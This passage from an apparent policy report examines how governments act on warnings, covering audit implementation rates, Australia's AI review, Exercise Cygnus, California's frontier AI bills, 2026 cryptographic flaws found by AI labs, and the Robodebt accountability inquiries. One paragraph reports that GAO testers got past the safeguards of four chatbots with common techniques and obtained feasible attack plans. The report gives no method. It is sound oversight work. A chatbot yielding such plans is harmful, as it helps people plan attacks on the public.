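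A completion rate also gives every recommendation the same weight. A department that publishes ten guidance documents but fails to build one power line has completed 91 per cent of its 11 recommendations, even if the power line mattered most.

Comparing rates within one auditor's records is safer. According to Legis1, the Defense Department had implemented 67 per cent of the recommendations GAO made to it five years earlier, compared with 77 per cent across the government. GAO assessed both sets of recommendations after the same length of time, so the gap probably reflects something about the department or the kind of work GAO asks it to do.

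### Wording that makes acceptance cheap

Australia's acceptance of all 18 Rapid Review recommendations is less impressive than it looks, because the Prime Minister's own department led the review and some of the recommendations would take the government very little effort to complete. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) describes four that differ widely in how much they require.

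| Subject | What the review asks for | The least that would complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reports | Consider them | A record that officials discussed the idea |
| Criminal penalties for AI companies | Examine the options, including a "failure to prevent" offence | An internal paper |
| Safety research by frontier companies | Encourage companies to do it in Australia | A meeting or a speech |
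| AI and national crisis plans | Consider the effects, then report findings and proposed changes by the end of 2026 | A report that others can check against the date |

The crisis plan recommendation also begins with "consider", but it specifies what to produce and by when. Under a similar version of the recommendation on incident reports, ministers would publish a decision by a set date and give reasons if they decided against mandatory reporting. The government could still refuse, but its refusal would be public.

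The softer wording can be defended. The reviewers had less than seven weeks between the publication of their terms of reference and the government's response, and a reporting rule needs careful definitions to avoid flooding officials with trivial reports. A group of officials may also think that ministers should decide whether to propose a new legal duty. The wording did no obvious harm, since Albanese announced on the same day that he planned to make companies report incidents. But the review did not require that announcement, so parliament should follow up on what he announced rather than on what the review recommended.

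### Nanotechnology after 2004

In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology, which means engineering materials at the scale of a few billionths of a metre. The academies delivered 21 recommendations in July 2004. They thought most nanotechnology posed no new danger, but worried that loose nanoparticles might behave differently in the body from larger pieces of the same substance. They asked the government to fund a research centre on the risks, at £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years.

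Ministers replied in February 2005. They welcomed the report and agreed that the country needed the research, but they did not fund the centre. They set up a group to coordinate research and expected scientists to apply for money through the usual competitions.

The academies had also asked for independent reviews of the government's progress after two and five years. The Council for Science and Technology, the government's senior scientific advisers, carried out the first and published it in March 2007. The council praised the government's work on public dialogue and international cooperation but was much more critical on the central concern. Over the previous five years, the government had spent an average of about £600,000 a year on research into the effects of nanomaterials on health and the environment, roughly a ninth of what the academies had wanted for the centre.

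Competition for research money, which normally helps to avoid funding weak projects, worked badly here because few toxicologists applied and because a regulator needs answers to particular questions whether or not scientists find them interesting. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh and elsewhere reported that some long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation when injected into mice. The academies had wanted the government to look for this sort of result, though it did not prove a danger to the public.

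The advisers could identify the gap because the academies had asked for a specific sum. If the academies had asked only for "more research", £600,000 a year might have seemed enough to meet the request.

### Computer security advice from 1991 to 2002

In *Computers at Risk* (1991), the US National Research Council called for agreed security principles that buyers could demand and sellers could meet, better records of security failures, more research, and a new private foundation to promote and evaluate security. The council returned to the subject several times during the 1990s.

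After the September 11 attacks, its computer science board reviewed this work in *Cybersecurity Today and Tomorrow* (2002). The board concluded that organisations had not followed much of the advice, and that the country's ability and willingness to deal with the threat had declined relative to the size of the threat. Many systems were far less secure than known good practice would have made them, so the problem in those cases was not a lack of research.

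Software companies, their customers and several government agencies each had to carry out part of the advice, and no one was responsible for all of it. Buyers couldn't easily tell secure software from insecure software, so a company that spent more on security might gain nothing and lose customers to a cheaper or faster rival. The board suggested that lawmakers consider making companies more liable for breaches and requiring reports of the most serious ones. Twenty years later, in 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting by operators of critical infrastructure. CISA then missed an October 2025 deadline for the detailed rules.

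The 2002 review is imperfect evidence because the council was judging the response to its own advice. It also did not score the recommendations one by one, so the review gives no implementation rate. The government had acted on some of them. In 2000 it relaxed export controls on encryption, broadly as a 1996 council report had advised. That change suited the software industry, while stronger liability would have cost the industry money.

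### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people from British government and health bodies took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of the response to a severe flu pandemic. The official report, finished in 2017, listed 22 detailed lessons and concluded that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic.

The government accepted this. Ministers ordered more work in early 2017, and officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to manage it. But from 2018 the government moved many of the people involved to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, and much of the pandemic work slowed or stopped. The Covid-19 Inquiry, which published its first report in July 2024, heard that officials had finished work on only eight of the 22 lessons when the pandemic arrived. The unfinished work included planning to expand social care in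 an emergency.

Some former ministers told the inquiry that the no-deal preparations had helped in other ways, for example by improving supplies of medicines. The readiness board had also drafted emergency legislation that the government used as a basis for the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. An implementation rate of 36 per cent excludes such half-finished work, some of which proved valuable.

It is also unclear how much difference the other 14 lessons would have made, because a government can carry out every recommendation from an exercise and still be unprepared for a different emergency. Cygnus tested how services would cope once flu had spread widely, so it did little to prepare Britain for mass testing or for stopping a new virus early. The inquiry criticised this narrow focus as well as the delays.

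Outsiders could not press for the missing work, because the government did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020. The inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with the findings published within three months and an action plan within six.

### Duties to respond

A duty to respond is meant to stop recipients from ignoring recommendations. The strictest versions require them to say whether they agree, what they will do, and when.

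| Who recommends | Who must respond | Deadline | What the recipient must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Transportation Safety Board | The Secretary of Transportation | 90 days | A timetable for action, or reasons for refusing |
| US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | The Secretary of Energy | 45 days, with a possible extension | Acceptance or rejection, then a plan for whatever the Secretary accepts |
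| UK select committees | The department concerned | Two months, by convention | A reply, with no set content |

The nuclear board's law is the strongest because it requires the Secretary of Energy to finish the work in an accepted plan within a year or tell Congress why it will take longer. Even so, the department has missed its targets by years. In 1994 the board urged it to make leftover plutonium and other dangerous materials safe, dealing with the most urgent within two to three years. The department accepted and wrote a plan, but in January 2000 the board issued a new recommendation because serious hazards remained.

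The transport board's experience with trains is similar. After a fatal crash in Connecticut in 1969, it began recommending automatic systems that stop trains before they collide. The government answered the board's letters for decades but did not require the systems on most lines, partly because of their cost. In September 2008 a crash in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. Congress required the systems the next month, and railways finished installing them in December 2020.

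These two cases can't show that the duties are useless, since the delays might have been longer without them. The transport board says recipients have adopted more than 80 per cent of its recommendations since 1967. The legal duty to reply may not explain that rate, because the board also sends recommendations to states, manufacturers and others who have no such duty. Its technical authority and the publicity around crashes may matter more than the deadline.

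The best evidence on British committees comes from Meghan Benton and Meg Russell's 2013 study of recommendations that seven committees made between 1997 and 2010. The government accepted about 40 per cent of them, and a similar share were at least partly carried out. Recommendations for small changes did better than those for large ones. Nearly every report received a reply, so a reply alone does not produce action. The study could not test what would have happened without the convention of replying, because it covered all the committees.

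Since 2019, an American law has required agencies to explain in their yearly budget documents what they are doing about GAO recommendations that have been open for more than a year. GAO's four-year implementation rate was 77 per cent in 2018, between 75 and 77 per cent for 2021 to 2023, and 70 per cent for 2024. This rough before-and-after comparison shows no sign that the law helped, though the pandemic disrupted agencies during this period and may have hidden a benefit.

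There is therefore good evidence that a duty to respond produces answers, but little evidence that it leads to action. Answers still have some value because they give a later committee or court a date, a promise and the name of the body that made it.

### When agencies withhold records

Auditors need to see an agency's records to confirm that it has done what it promised. In 2025 and 2026, GAO spent 18 months examining how six agencies had protected data from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting initiative that placed its staff inside them. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that four agencies gave incomplete information and two, the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs, did not respond to GAO's requests.

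The agencies gave several reasons for withholding the records. Three cited ongoing lawsuits or the nature of the information. The consumer finance bureau complained of an undue burden. The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration argued that GAO had no authority to conduct an audit for a committee's senior opposition member. In all, two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

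GAO replied that it had a legal right to the records and had protected similar material in earlier audits. The worry about lawsuits had some basis, since documents can affect a case. But GAO must keep records as confidential as the agency does, so an agency could have shared many of them without making them public. Federal law also lets GAO sue for records, though the audit could easily stop being useful before the lawsuit ended.

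GAO has met milder resistance in its AI work. The White House budget and science offices declined to meet with GAO staff for a 2025 review of federal AI requirements, although the science office sent written comments (GAO).

Agencies that withhold information can distort their implementation rates in both directions. If an agency has carried out a recommendation but won't provide evidence, GAO has to leave the recommendation open, and the agency's rate is too low. If the agency withholds records during the original audit, GAO may never find the problem and so make no recommendation, which leaves the rate higher than it should be.

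For some questions, auditors can collect the evidence themselves. In spring 2026, GAO staff covertly tested four of the most widely used chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that each produced a feasible plan for a harmful attack in less than 12 hours. The chatbots' safeguards responded every time, for example by refusing or by suspending an account, but the testers got past them with common techniques. The information was not new, but the chatbots assembled it in hours, when a person might have needed weeks or months.

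Four successful tests by professional investigators do not show how often an ordinary user would succeed, and the companies have released newer models since the spring. Because the tests concern private products, they do not count toward GAO's implementation rate unless GAO makes a related recommendation to an agency or Congress. But GAO could repeat the tests on the newer models to check whether the safeguards have improved, without requesting documents from anyone.

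## Warnings that governments acted on quickly

Explaining why governments delay also requires looking at cases where they acted quickly, because whatever seems to have caused a delay may have been just as common in those cases. In the four cases below, a government took its first practical step within about two years of the warning, and usually much sooner. By comparison, the silica dust rule came 42 years after the recommendation.

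### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In 2026, while testing unreleased AI models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered flaws in some of the cryptography that internet security depends on. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said the flaws lay in the underlying mathematics and were not an immediate threat to the public. The flaws do not affect the newer standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies named no algorithms and kept their methods secret.

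The US government had already gone public three days earlier. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks. In a press release on 2 December, the NSA (2026) advised the owners, operators and vendors of those networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography. It told them to list where they depend on older algorithms, write the new requirements into purchases and plan to replace equipment they could not update. Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight large technology companies backed the effort the same day. Anthropic and OpenAI have since brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

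Outsiders cannot calculate exactly how long the government took, because the companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly" but withhold the dates of discovery. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies and the administration had been talking privately since the summer. If the talks began between 21 June and 22 September, the NSA's public call came 10 to 23 weeks later. The government probably took its first practical step before that call, when it asked the companies to pause this line of research. It is unclear whether all of them paused it.

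In the cryptography case, at least three companies took their warning to people who could judge it, at the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. OpenAI had reported the Medicare incident to a public inbox, where staff took it for an ordinary website flaw.

The NSA also had a remedy to recommend. It had set out quantum-resistant requirements for national security systems four years earlier (NSA, 2022). NIST finished the main replacement standards in August 2024, and *NIST Releases Post-Quantum Encryption Standards* (2024) describes them as "ready for immediate use". *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that buyers for national security systems were already due to start requiring quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases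 on 1 January 2027, 30 days after the NSA's call.

Civilian agencies also had people in charge and deadlines. President Trump's order of 22 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) put the White House budget office and the National Cyber Director in charge of the switch and gave each agency 30 days to name an official to lead its part. By the end of 2030, agencies must change how their most important systems exchange secret keys, and by the end of 2031, how those systems sign data. Officials who received the companies' warning could therefore tell people to speed up existing work without first negotiating who should do it.

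Preparation for quantum attacks on encryption had been slow. In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break widely used encryption. NIST asked for replacement algorithms in 2016 and took eight years to publish the first standards. In November 2024, GAO's *Future of Cybersecurity* was still calling for leadership to finish defining the national strategy against this threat. If the companies had found the same weaknesses in 2014, the NSA would have had no finished post-quantum standard to recommend.

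The case for hurrying rests partly on the NSA's statement that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later. The mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem as a simple inequality. If data must stay secret for *x* years, the switch takes *y* years and an attacker can break the old encryption in *z* years, some data will be exposed when

*x* + *y* > *z*.

An agency whose files must stay secret for ten years, and which needs four years to switch, is at risk if an attack is less than 14 years away. If it can switch in two years, it is at risk only if the attack is less than 12 years away. This makes the benefit of speed unusually easy to explain to an official, even when nobody knows when an attack will come.

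The NSA's call to switch quickly to post-quantum cryptography surprised the security researcher Bruce Schneier. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) points out that the replacement algorithms are all relatively new. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations with sensitive data to speed up, but recommended a "measured approach" for most users. Operators of essential services may also lack the money or staff to move quickly, which the NSA's advice did not provide.

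The public warning was confusing. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on the day the NSA described a "significant threat", it also joined two other agencies in saying that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, since a danger can be serious without being immediate. But Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how severe the threat was while cryptocurrencies plunged. Otto linked the call to papers Anthropic had released two days earlier on the mathematics behind the new standards. Anthropic later said the weaknesses were unrelated to those papers, and NIST (2026) said it remained confident in the standards.

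VandeHei also reports that the administration has privately rejected or pulled back several AI models, and compares this to a secret regulatory regime. If that is right, the government acts on some AI warnings much faster than public records suggest, and outsiders cannot check whether it stopped the right models.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018. Senior members of congressional committees picked 12 of the 15 commissioners, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. In its final report, the commission warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era."

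Before that report came out, the commission issued recommendations every quarter in 2020, timed to the annual defence authorisation act. Congress has passed that act every year for six decades, so a committee that liked a proposal had a bill to put it in. Congress enacted the defence act on 1 January 2021, about nine months after the commission published its first quarterly set in the spring. The act contained several of the commission's proposals, including permission for the defence secretary to set up a steering committee on emerging technology.

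The commission published its final report on 1 March 2021, with draft legislation and executive orders that officials could adapt. It stayed open until 1 October and used those seven months to press for adoption of its recommendations. Schmidt then founded a private organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue the work. The government's AI advisers on adverse events had no comparable bill, draft or campaign.

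Congress may have listened because the commission wanted the United States to build more AI. The advice suited both parties' worries about China. It also suited the technology industry, and executives or scientists from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sat on the commission. Most of the commission's proposals gave agencies new staff, money or authority, while the Gladstone plan asked the government to restrict companies.

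The commission's record only partly supports this explanation. Congress did not adopt the commission's plan to double civilian AI research spending every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, or its proposal for a national academy to train digital specialists. Both would have built capability, but they needed a lot of money or a new institution. One proposal for restraint did succeed. The commission wanted the government to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and the Biden administration made a similar commitment in its October 2022 nuclear review. That commitment required no new money or institution because it restated existing policy.

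Cheap proposals therefore did fairly well whether they favoured building AI or restraining it, but expensive ones did better if they favoured building. Congress provided about $39 billion for chip factories in August 2022. The commission had urged such funding, although a chip shortage and the prospect of jobs probably mattered more. No restriction on AI companies of comparable cost has passed. Support for building AI seems to have helped most when a proposal was expensive and also had other powerful backers.

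### California's two frontier AI bills

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener to prevent catastrophic harm from the most expensive AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law focused only on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

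Newsom also named experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help develop an alternative. Their report of 17 June 2025 warned that powerful AI could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm without proper safeguards. It recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers, reporting of adverse events and outside assessment of models. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, 104 days after the report and a year after the veto.

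| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
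| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training computing for a first serious violation, and 30 per cent for later ones | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum penalty for a first serious violation would have been at least $10 million, at least ten times the maximum under SB 53. The state also lost its clearest power to act before a release. An official who reads an alarming safety framework under SB 53 cannot simply use that law to forbid the model.

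California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, a requirement that became more important after that summer's incidents. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the earlier SB 1047.

Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 does not fully explain why he vetoed it but signed SB 53. SB 53's heaviest duties still apply only to large companies with models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, so a small, specialised model can escape them just as it would have escaped SB 1047. SB 53 was easier to accept because its duties were lighter than SB 1047's. Wiener had also introduced SB 53 as a narrower bill in January 2025, so he could add the transparency rules in July instead of starting again.

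The year's wait was useful because Newsom asked named people to answer a question and Wiener kept a bill ready for their answer. Australia did neither when it paused its guardrails. But the 104-day figure makes California look slightly faster than it was. The state took almost 20 months to enact a law after SB 1047 was introduced in February 2024, and some supporters of that bill would say that its main protections never became law.

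### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, postponed his plan to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium after colleagues objected that the virus could cause tumours in animals.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers worldwide to postpone the experiments that worried them most. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee. NIH did so in October, less than three months later. Researchers appear to have observed the pause, although no law required it.

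About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether the work could resume. They agreed that most of it could, with precautions matched to the estimated risk, and that some experiments were too dangerous to attempt. Agreement was far from complete. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now thought the pause should end, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that provisional precautions would become law.

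NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, almost 16 months after Asilomar and 23 months after the letter. They banned some experiments and set four levels of physical containment for the rest, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities for the most dangerous work. They also required weakened bacteria for some experiments, so that an escaped microbe would probably die. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its NIH funding.

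NIH could move quickly because it funded much of the research and could attach conditions to its grants without a new law from Congress. Laboratories that handled infectious diseases already knew how to contain microbes. The scientists who gave the warning would also have to follow the rules, and a short pause was a small sacrifice compared with a permanent ban.

The guidelines did not bind private companies, and Congress passed none of the several bills it considered in 1977, partly because scientists lobbied against them. The Asilomar organisers had left biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory, the city council imposed its own temporary halt in July 1976 and asked a group of residents to review the risks.

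NIH began relaxing its guidelines on recombinant DNA research in 1978, as researchers gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen. It could do this without a new law, which probably made the strict first version easier for scientists to accept. The main weakness of the comparison with frontier AI is that private companies fund most of that work, so the government cannot control it by withholding grants.

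### Comparing the four cases

| | Cryptography | National Security Commission | California | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Companies' private reports, from summer 2026 | First quarterly advice, spring 2020 | Expert report, June 2025 | Asilomar meeting, February 1975 |
| First binding or major public action | NSA's call, December 2026 (advice) | Defence act, January 2021 | SB 53, September 2025 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 |
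| Time between them | Probably 10 to 23 weeks | About 9 months | 104 days | Almost 16 months |
| Ownership | NSA, with other agencies for civilian systems | Congressional defence committees | The governor and the bill's author | NIH |
| Cost | High, but mostly planned already | Low for many adopted proposals | Low for large developers | Modest |
| Available remedy | Finished standards | Draft proposals and a yearly bill | A bill already in progress | Known containment methods |
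| Agreement among experts | Strong on switching, weaker on haste | Strong within the commission | Divided over SB 1047, closer on transparency | Strong on caution, weaker on details |
| Political fit | Good for both government and industry | Good, because of rivalry with China | Better for SB 53 than for SB 1047 | Good, because it avoided new legislation |

All four warnings had an owner and a remedy within reach. That is suggestive, but four cases are very weak evidence of a general rule. Even if only 47 per cent of quick responses had an owner, four chosen at random would all have one about 5 per cent of the time (0.47⁴). These four are also well-known cases picked for their speed, not a random sample.

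The table also cannot separate the effects of the five conditions. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. The conditions affect one another, too. For example, a finished standard makes it easier to act, and a politically popular proposal attracts people willing to take responsibility for it.

These few cases are enough to show that governments do not always need a disaster before they act, because the main feared harm had not happened in any of them. A responsible agency and a known remedy do not alone guarantee quick action. OSHA had the authority for decades to tighten the limit on silica dust, and employers knew how to reduce exposure, but the rule was costly and had determined opponents.

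A fairer test would also include slow responses and mistaken warnings, such as the warning that led to the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign. That campaign also had someone responsible for it, a vaccine that manufacturers could make and broad support from scientific advisers, so the conditions that speed up a good response can also speed up a mistaken one.

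## Establishing who knew what

When a government acts quickly on a warning, its ministers usually say who decided and why. After a harmful delay the same information is harder to get, because the people who have it risk blame.

The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or inquiry. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Accountability in this sense differs from guilt, since an official can explain a decision, satisfy the forum and keep their job.

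### What "the government knew" can mean

People who say that a government knew about a danger may mean that the organisation received the warning, that a named person read it, that this person understood it, or that this person could have acted on it.

Separate evidence is needed to show that an official received a warning, read it, understood it and had the power to act on it. A mail log can prove receipt. A signature suggests that somebody read a document, although busy people sign things they have only skimmed. The best evidence of understanding is usually what the person wrote or did next. The power to act depends on the person's rank, budget and legal authority at the time. The tabled emails about Australia's Medicare portal, for instance, show the minute OpenAI's message arrived but not what its first reader thought it meant.

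An accusation can fail even when every part of it is probably true. Suppose an investigator is 80 per cent sure that an office received a warning, and 80 per cent sure of each further claim if the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is

0.8⁴ = 0.41, or 41 per cent.

### The Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was an automated scheme that the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to find and recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax office records, divided it by 26, and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. If that amount was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight, and they could not show that it was wrong, the government demanded money back.

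Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her yearly income of A$26,000 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight. The system would therefore calculate A$13,000 in unreported income for her time on benefits, and she would have to find old payslips to disprove it.

In his June 2021 judgment approving a settlement, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court put the debts the government had wrongly claimed at about A$1.76 billion, from about 433,000 people. The government had collected roughly A$751 million of that, though some news reports, including one in the Otago Daily Times, say it recovered the full A$1.76 billion. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, and Canberra Daily notes that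 the scheme was linked to a number of suicides. Compensation is still under way. In September 2026 the government planned a law to make payments to about 125,000 people tax free, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

### The legal advice and what ministers heard

The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, set out the idea in June 2014 without identifying the law as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, sought its own legal advice and learned late that year that averaging "did not accord with legislation" (LSJ, an Australian law journal). The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found no evidence that DSS had passed this advice to DHS. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, said at a hearing that one department kept asking for advice without getting it, while the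 other had it and did not share it (SBS).

DHS did learn what DSS had concluded. On 12 February 2015, DHS sent a minute to Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later Prime Minister. According to the Royal Commission's reading of the minute, as set out in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), officials had written that averaging would need a change in the law and was likely to give wrong fortnightly figures, and had linked it to savings of about A$1 billion. On 20 February, Morrison authorised the two departments to develop the proposal further.

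A week later Mark Withnell, a senior DHS manager, told two DSS officials that the revised proposal would not use averaging. He also deleted the reference to averaging from the draft Cabinet proposal and added a statement that the way of assessing income would not change. On 25 March a Cabinet committee approved the proposal, whose papers said no change in the law was necessary.

By the end of 2016, people were complaining publicly about false debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. DSS gave the Ombudsman the 2014 legal advice along with newer, more favourable advice from 2017. According to the Royal Commission, DSS also claimed that the original advice had concerned a different proposal, and withheld the instructions to the lawyers that would have shown this was false. The Ombudsman therefore had the warning but was misled about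 what it meant. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the scheme, which had been paused, soon resumed.

| | What they received | What they understood | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSS officials | Legal advice, late 2014 | At first, that averaging needed a new law; some later changed their minds | Object to the Cabinet proposal |
| Withnell | DSS's view that the law had to change | That averaging was central to the plan, though he may have thought it lawful | Correct the draft |
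| Morrison | The DHS minute, February 2015 | Disputed | Question the proposal or hold it back |
| Ombudsman | The 2014 advice, with a misleading explanation | That the scheme was lawful | Investigate and publish, but not stop the scheme |

### Two investigations of the same officials

The Royal Commission reported on 7 July 2023. In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes described "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal that the scheme had no legal basis. Holmes found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew that DSS had wanted a change in the law and did not ask why the final proposal said none was needed. The commission also wrote that Stuart Robert, a later minister, had publicly defended the accuracy of the debts with statistics "which he knew could not be right". Shorten, who quotes that passage in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*,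 was a political opponent of both men.

In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred Morrison and five public servants to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In April 2024 the NACC decided not to act, saying that the Royal Commission had already explored the conduct fully and that a further investigation was unlikely to find significant new evidence. After complaints, the NACC's inspector found that the NACC's head had mishandled a declared conflict of interest involving one of the six. The NACC then asked Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, to reconsider the decision, and in February 2025 he decided that the NACC should investigate all six.

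The NACC had been partly right about the evidence. The documents it obtained largely duplicated ones it already had, but it also heard 39 witnesses over 35 days of private hearings and reached different conclusions from Holmes about several of the people involved.

On 11 March 2026 NACC published its finding that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had misled DSS officials in 2015 and that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four of corruption. It referred nobody for prosecution, because there was not enough admissible evidence and a criminal court could not use the key admissions the two had made to investigators. Withnell and Wilson had both retired, so the damage was mainly to their reputations. The government then moved to publish the sealed chapter, as Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek announced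 in their *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*.

The disagreement between Holmes and NACC about Morrison is the most useful part for judging other officials. NACC accepted his evidence that he saw no conflict between the February minute and the March proposal. Departments often disagreed about a proposal early on and settled their differences later. Ministers treated the final version as a guarantee from the heads of the departments, and the March proposal was one of 51 from the social services portfolio in a single budget. NACC also thought that if Morrison had asked, he would probably have received a reassuring answer, because by then DSS staff had persuaded themselves that averaging was lawful. Holmes had thought that if Morrison had asked, Wilson would have told him that DHS had apparently dropped averaging.

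Morrison had made a similar argument in his 2023 *Speech to Parliament on the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, saying that government would become unworkable if ministers had to relitigate the details of every submission. That overstates what Holmes expected. Morrison had approved a paper that named a legal obstacle, and less than five weeks later he put forward one that said there was none, so he needed to ask only one question. NACC argues more convincingly that the answer might have changed nothing, although its account of how ministers worked relies heavily on Morrison's own testimony, which nobody contradicted.

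In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) said the NACC's report showed that his evidence about a longstanding practice of averaging was not untrue. The NACC found that officials had long used averaging as a last resort, usually after staff had looked for better information. But it expressly left open whether anyone had told Morrison about this at the time.

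The two bodies also applied different tests. By convention, an Australian minister answers to Cabinet and parliament for a department's failures even when not personally at fault. NACC had to decide whether each person had been dishonest or had breached the public's trust, and it needed stronger evidence for more serious allegations. It agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms of how officials ran the scheme, but wrote that serious maladministration is often not corruption. Justice Murphy had made the same distinction in 2021, concluding that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but that there was little evidence they actually knew the scheme was unlawful.

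One body's findings against an official can remain in force even after another body clears that official. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times between them over Robodebt.

### The problem of many hands

No single person committed all of the wrongdoing in Robodebt's approval. The lawyers who saw the problem had no control over the policy, and the officials who designed the scheme did not have the lawyers' advice. Ministers relied on the heads of departments, who relied on their staff.

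So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result, and each of them can point to somebody else. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He considered two common solutions and found both inadequate. Blaming whoever is in charge can condemn a minister for something the minister could not have known. Blaming the whole organisation treats an official who objected the same as one who lied.

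Thompson proposed judging officials one at a time. He held an official responsible if something they did or failed to do helped cause the outcome, and if they could not fairly plead ignorance or compulsion. He considered ignorance a poor excuse for someone who should have found out. In later work he added that somebody should also be responsible for designing the organisation to catch such failures.

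On this view, responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. If two officials stayed silent when either could have stopped a scheme by speaking up, neither is only half responsible for it. Withnell's deception does not excuse the DSS officials who realised before the Cabinet meeting that the scheme still used averaging. But they had come to believe it was lawful, which may excuse them, at least in part.

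Thompson's method works less well when everyone acted reasonably. A lawyer can advise carefully, a manager can assume the advice reached the right place, and a minister can trust the manager, yet the warning still gets lost. That leaves only the people who designed the process to blame, and they may have retired years earlier. The same problem affects some AI warnings, such as the findings of Britain's AI Security Institute, for which two departments and the Prime Minister's office have each had some responsibility.

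### Hindsight

An investigator reads the files already knowing what happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much such knowledge affects judgment.

Students at Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group was not told the result. Each of the other four groups was told that a different outcome had happened, so three of the groups were given a false one.

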